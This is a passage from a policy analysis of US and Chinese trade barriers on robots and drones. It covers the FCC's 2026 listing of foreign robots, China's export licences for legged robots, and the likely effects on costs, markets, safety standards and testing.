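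Some governments later made concessions. Canada matched the 100 percent American tariff in 2024, then agreed in January 2026 to admit up to 49,000 Chinese electric cars a year at 6.1 percent in return for lower Chinese duties on its farm exports. Turkey used a 40 percent tariff to persuade BYD to promise a local factory, but the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against Turkey's restrictions in 2026, according to a trade bulletin from the Shenzhen government.

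### Drones

Civilian drones are a closer precedent. DJI, a private Chinese company based in Shenzhen, dominates the market. Its drones carry cameras and radios, so foreign governments objected mainly on security grounds. American rivals could not match its prices. 3D Robotics stopped making drones in 2016 and GoPro in 2018.

The US Army stopped using DJI drones in 2017, and Congress barred most federal purchases in 2023. Police forces, farmers and hobbyists kept buying them. On 22 December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) put essentially all foreign-made drones and their critical components on its Covered List, according to *In Unexpected First-of-its-Kind Action, FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*. New equipment on this list cannot get the FCC authorisation that most electronic devices need to be sold in the United States.

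The FCC has changed the drone rules several times since. It exempted drones the Pentagon had already cleared and those with enough American parts, and in July 2026 it extended both exceptions to 2028. In the same month it asked for comments on banning sales of foreign "military-grade" drones (Edwards (2026), in *FCC Extends Drone Exceptions, Seeks Comment on Foreign Military-Grade Drone Ban*). As the law firm Pillsbury pointed out, that ban would cover models the FCC had already approved. Foreign robots still on sale in America could face the same reversal.

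The original rules also stopped makers from updating software on drones already in use. The FCC later accepted that this could make the drones less secure and now allows updates until 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *FCC reverses course, allows software updates for foreign-made drones and routers*.

China retaliated by using its control of parts. In October 2024 it imposed sanctions on Skydio, the largest American drone maker, which depended on a Chinese battery supplier. Skydio had to ration batteries to one per drone for several months. In June 2026 China put ten more American firms on its export control list, including Red Cat and Teal Drones (Thomson Reuters' *China publishes decision adding 10 US entities to export control list* (2026)).

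### The American bar on new robots

On 28 July 2026 the FCC added all foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List. The category includes humanoids, four-legged robots, warehouse robots and robot vacuum cleaners, if they weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg) and have sensors, a network connection and control software.

| Product | Effect of the listing |
|---|---|
| New foreign-made model | No import or sale without approval from the Department of War (the US defence department) |
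| Model the FCC authorised earlier | Still on sale, with software updates until at least January 2029 |
| Hardware change to an authorised model | Needs a waiver |
| Robot that someone already owns | No effect |
| Robot built in the US with more than 65% American parts by cost | Not covered |
| Motors, joints or batteries sold separately | Not covered |
| Fixed factory arms | Not covered |

The FCC acted on a finding by an interagency body that the White House had convened. The body found that foreign robots create a supply chain vulnerability and a cybersecurity risk to critical infrastructure, according to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026), which quotes the finding. The body warned that "malign actors" could spy on Americans using the robots' data or take control of the robots remotely.

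It also cited real incidents. One was a flaw, discovered in early 2026, that gave outsiders access to camera feeds and home maps from as many as 7,000 household robots, according to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). Another was the takeover flaw in Unitree's robots.

The FCC's test does not closely match these concerns. The agency borrowed the Buy American rule, which bases a robot's origin on where the factory is and what the parts cost, according to Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). A robot with Chinese-designed software could escape the listing if an American plant built it from mostly American parts, while a secure robot from Germany or Japan would need a waiver. To apply, the maker must submit a plan for moving production to the United States, and the deadline is 1 January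 2028.

An FCC (2026) fact sheet says the listing does not affect federal purchases. Congress is dealing with those separately. In July, the House of Representatives passed a defence bill that would bar the Pentagon from buying humanoids made by foreign adversaries, including China (Cleary Trade Watch's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026)).

The hardware rule could also leave existing robots less safe. A maker that wanted to add a separate safety controller or better force sensors to an authorised model would need a waiver. The FCC granted the first waiver for a robot's hardware in October 2026, according to *Covered List Roundup*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley.

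### China's export licences

China's commerce ministry called the listing protectionism and threatened countermeasures (Dao Insights' *US blocks new foreign-made humanoid robots*). On 30 November the ministry and the customs administration issued export controls in Announcement No. 63 of 2026. From 29 December, exporters need a licence for any robot with four or more legs that reaches at least one of the thresholds below.

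| | Walks on feet | Has wheels on its legs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight with battery | 80 kg | 80 kg |
| Weight without battery | 65 kg | 65 kg |
| Works stably at | 55°C or above, or −30°C or below | Same |
| Communication | Radio set or satellite link | Same |
| Top speed | 20 km/h | 25 km/h |
| Range | 15 km | 25 km |
| Jump | 60 cm | 100 cm |
| Climb | 30 cm | 80 cm |

Unitree advertises its B2 robot dog as faster than 6 metres per second, or 21.6 km/h, so the B2 would need a licence on speed alone. The controls also cover joints designed for these robots if their torque exceeds 200 newton-metres and their torque per kilogram exceeds 100 newton-metres. A joint just over the first limit is therefore covered only if it weighs less than about 2 kg.

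The commerce ministry says the military can use these legged robot-related items for reconnaissance and bomb disposal. Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026) adds that China will approve export applications that meet the requirements and that it notified some trading partners in advance.

The hardware rule excludes robots with one or two legs, including humanoids, unless they can join together into a controlled machine. But the rules on software and technology apply to every type of legged robot. They cover operating systems, simulators, and systems for collecting data and training models, as well as the know-how behind dexterous hands, motion control and navigation. Motion control for basic research is exempt. It is unclear from the announcement whether an operating system already installed on a humanoid needs its own licence.

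Unitree's shares fell by as much as 9.2 percent after the announcement, according to *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools* (Stan, 2026).

National security is a plausible reason to control heavy robot dogs, but it explains less well why the software rules cover two-legged robots, whose hardware China does not control. One likely motive is to keep the know-how in China. In 2025 the government put similar limits on technology for making battery materials.

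These rules could prevent robot makers from building factories abroad to avoid tariffs, as solar and car companies did. A Chinese firm that built humanoids in Hungary or Mexico would have to share its control software and hand designs with the new plant, and would probably need a licence to do so. It would also need Beijing's permission to set up the American production that Washington demands in return for a waiver. If officials grant licences freely, the rules will only cause delays and paperwork. If they don't, China will export finished humanoids but not the technology to make them.

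### Chips and magnets

Each side also controls something the other needs. The United States has restricted exports of its most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. Robot companies use such chips in data centres to train models, but the smaller Nvidia computers inside the robots have remained available. Washington could restrict those computers too, which would hurt most of China's leading makers until they switched to domestic chips.

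China makes about 90 percent of the world's rare-earth magnets, which robots use in their joint motors. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for magnets containing any of seven rare earths. Within weeks, some car factories in the United States, Europe and Japan stopped work for lack of parts. Elon Musk said the shortage had also affected Tesla's humanoid, Optimus.

China has more leverage in the short run, because a robot can't move without motors, while a Chinese firm can keep selling its current models without the newest training chips. The balance could shift over several years because other countries are building magnet plants and Chinese companies still have to find substitutes for both Nvidia's chips and its software.

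### Europe, Japan and South Korea

The EU has not copied the American ban. Its machinery law applies to robots from every country, and it has proposed a law that would let it exclude high-risk foreign suppliers from critical sectors such as energy. The Shenzhen trade office reported in July 2026 that the EU had also tightened its screening of foreign investment, which could make it harder for Chinese firms to open plants there. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia expects the American ban to have a "minimal" overall effect on Chinese makers, many of which see Europe as their main destination (Humanoid Guide's *US bans new humanoid robot imports from foreign makers*).

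Those exports could lead the EU to impose duties. It did so about two years after the first solar glut and one year after the car price war began. At the same pace, a humanoid glut between 2027 and 2029 would bring duties between 2028 and 2031. But Europe has few humanoid makers to complain, and many European factories would welcome cheap robots. There is perhaps a one in three chance that the EU will put duties or origin-based limits on Chinese humanoids by the end of 2030.

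Japan supplies many of the best precision parts, but its relations with China have worsened. In January 2026 China banned exports of dual-use (civilian and military) goods to Japanese military users, according to the law firm Han Kun. The legged robots and software on the new list will come under that ban automatically. China also put twenty Japanese organisations on its export control list in the summer.

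South Korea is protecting its industrial robot makers and investing in humanoids. In 2025 its trade commission proposed provisional duties of 21 to 44 percent on robot arms from Japan and China, and the government formed an alliance of companies and universities to develop a commercial humanoid by 2028. Hyundai, which owns the American robot maker Boston Dynamics, plans a US plant that could make 30,000 robots a year. Building there gives Hyundai an advantage under the FCC listing, provided it can find enough American parts.

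### What the bars protect, and what they cost

Koetsier (2026) collected opinions from the robot industry in *8 Experts Weigh In On The FCC Foreign Robot Ban*. Gavin Kenneally, who runs robot dog maker Ghost Robotics, supports the ban and says Chinese robots in the United States already carry spyware. Samuel Reeves of FORT Robotics, a safety technology company, thinks the ban is too broad because it affects allies. Brad Porter of Cobot calls it a "sensible first step" but warns that protection does not produce leadership.

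The security argument is strongest for robots in homes, power stations and military suppliers, where a mobile camera is a risk even if the robot's maker is honest. Software audits and rules on where data goes would address part of that risk for any robot, but officials would have to repeat the audits with every update, so a rule based on country of origin is easier to enforce.

The industrial argument has some support from the car market, where the United States acted before Chinese brands had arrived. *Did the FCC just ban foreign robots*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, describes the result for robots as a "protected commercial market". The solar industry shows that a closed market is not enough without affordable parts or subsidies for producers.

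Suppose American parts cost k times as much as Chinese ones, and a maker replaces a share s of its Chinese parts. American parts then make up

sk / (sk + 1 − s)

of the total cost of parts. If they cost twice as much (k = 2), the maker has to replace about 48 percent of the parts to reach the 65 percent threshold, and its parts bill rises by 48 percent. If they cost three times as much, the bill rises by about 76 percent. When the threshold goes up to 75 percent in 2029, the increases become 60 and 100 percent.

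Koetsier cites a higher estimate from OpenMind, a robot software company, that prices could triple from $50,000 to $150,000. Parts alone could not cause that at the 65 percent threshold. The remaining Chinese parts would make up 35 percent of the new parts bill and cost less than the entire old bill, so the new bill would be less than 2.9 times the old one. Higher wages and small production runs would add to the cost, but tripling looks like an upper limit.

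In the worst case that IDC (2026) modelled, Americans buy 41 percent fewer humanoids in 2027 than they would without the listing, and 58 percent fewer in 2030. IDC found a deeper cut for humanoids than for any other kind of robot. The percentages are large partly because the market is still small, and the worst case may not happen if the Department of War approves many applications.

Research may suffer first. American software developers rely heavily on Chinese robots, according to Caixin's *U.S. Takes Aim at Chinese Robot-Makers With Sweeping Import Ban* (2026). K&L Gates reports that the FCC has also proposed cutting the number of foreign robots a company can import for research from 4,000 to 40. Forty robots may be enough to test a design, but not to collect the large amounts of data that training requires.

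The United States will probably still keep most new Chinese humanoids off its market at the end of 2030 (perhaps a 75 percent chance). Washington has kept its main duties on Chinese solar cells since 2012 and its restrictions on DJI since 2017, and American robot makers now have an interest in keeping the ban on new Chinese robots. But Semafor's *FCC ban on new Chinese robots also hits US firms* suggests that Washington could use the ban as a bargaining chip, as Canada did with its car tariff.

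### Where the surplus goes

When a large market closes, some of the surplus goes to other countries. Pakistan, which had almost no solar industry to protect, imported about 17 GW of Chinese panels in 2024, which gave households and factories cheap electricity. Countries in Southeast Asia, the Gulf and Latin America could benefit from cheap robots in the same way.

Robots are riskier than solar panels for a country with few inspectors. A buyer can check a panel's output with a meter, but testing how a humanoid falls requires a laboratory and a spare robot. The motorcycle story in *Qiushi*, though thinly documented, suggests that Chinese firms may cut quality when they compete on price in such markets. So far there is no evidence that makers sell worse humanoids abroad than at home. The more likely danger is that they will sell the same robots in places where nobody enforces safety distances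 or records injuries.

### Whose standards spread

A country that imports most of its robots from China could end up using Chinese standards without choosing them. Chinese contractors used Chinese standards to build Indonesia's first high-speed railway, which opened in 2023. Chinese electric cars have brought China's charging plug to Central Asia. In Europe, Chinese carmakers fit the European plug, because the EU is a large market with its own rules. Chinese standards have spread mainly where the buyer had no standard and Chinese firms supplied the whole system.

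Foreign buyers of humanoids could rely on Chinese standards for the next few years. China's first six national standards for humanoids take effect in April 2027, while the main international safety standard for walking robots was still a committee draft in mid-2026. A ministry or port operator writing a tender in 2027 could copy the Chinese figures because no international ones exist. Most of these figures concern how well a robot walks and grasps, so the tender would include few requirements for how it must stop or fall.

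WTO rules require members to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, so most governments would find it easier to adopt a finished ISO standard than a Chinese national one. Chinese experts also work on ISO standards, and a Chinese proposal adopted there would have more influence abroad than a national standard. The most likely result is that rich countries use ISO safety rules, other countries use a mixture of ISO and Chinese rules, and Chinese performance figures are common in purchase contracts.

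A dominant company can also spread a safety feature through its products. DJI built geofencing into its drones, which kept them from flying near airports even in countries that had no such rule. It replaced the block with a warning in Europe in 2024 and in the United States in 2025. If Unitree and AgiBot used their robots' basic software to limit how hard the robots can hit, most humanoids sold worldwide would have the limit, but the companies could remove it with an update.

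### Does rivalry weaken testing?

Rivalry gives each government a reason to avoid tests that would slow its own robot makers. In the United States, a domestically built humanoid with enough American parts is outside the FCC listing even if it has never been tested for safety, because the listing does not cover falls or blows. K&L Gates notes that the FCC's 2027 plan includes robotics among the fields where the agency intends to help America win its competition with China. Officials with that goal are unlikely to support a long approval process for American robots.

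China faces similar pressure, and its June deployment drive already requires results before the standards are ready. The export rules require makers to declare the weight, speed and range of robots close to the thresholds, but not safety results. But a serious accident involving a Chinese robot abroad would damage the whole industry's reputation, so Beijing has a reason to want binding rules before exports grow.

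Access to a demanding market has improved the safety of Chinese cars before. In 2007 the Brilliance BS6, a saloon bound for Europe, received one star in a crash test by the German motoring club ADAC. In 2022 BYD's Atto 3 earned five stars from Europe's crash-test programme. Chinese carmakers had many other reasons to improve in those fifteen years, but they needed good ratings to win European customers.

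Europe could have the same influence on humanoids, since it is open to Chinese makers and its machinery law is binding. The United States gives up most of that influence by barring new Chinese models, because a maker that cannot sell them there has no reason to design them to American safety requirements, however strict those become.
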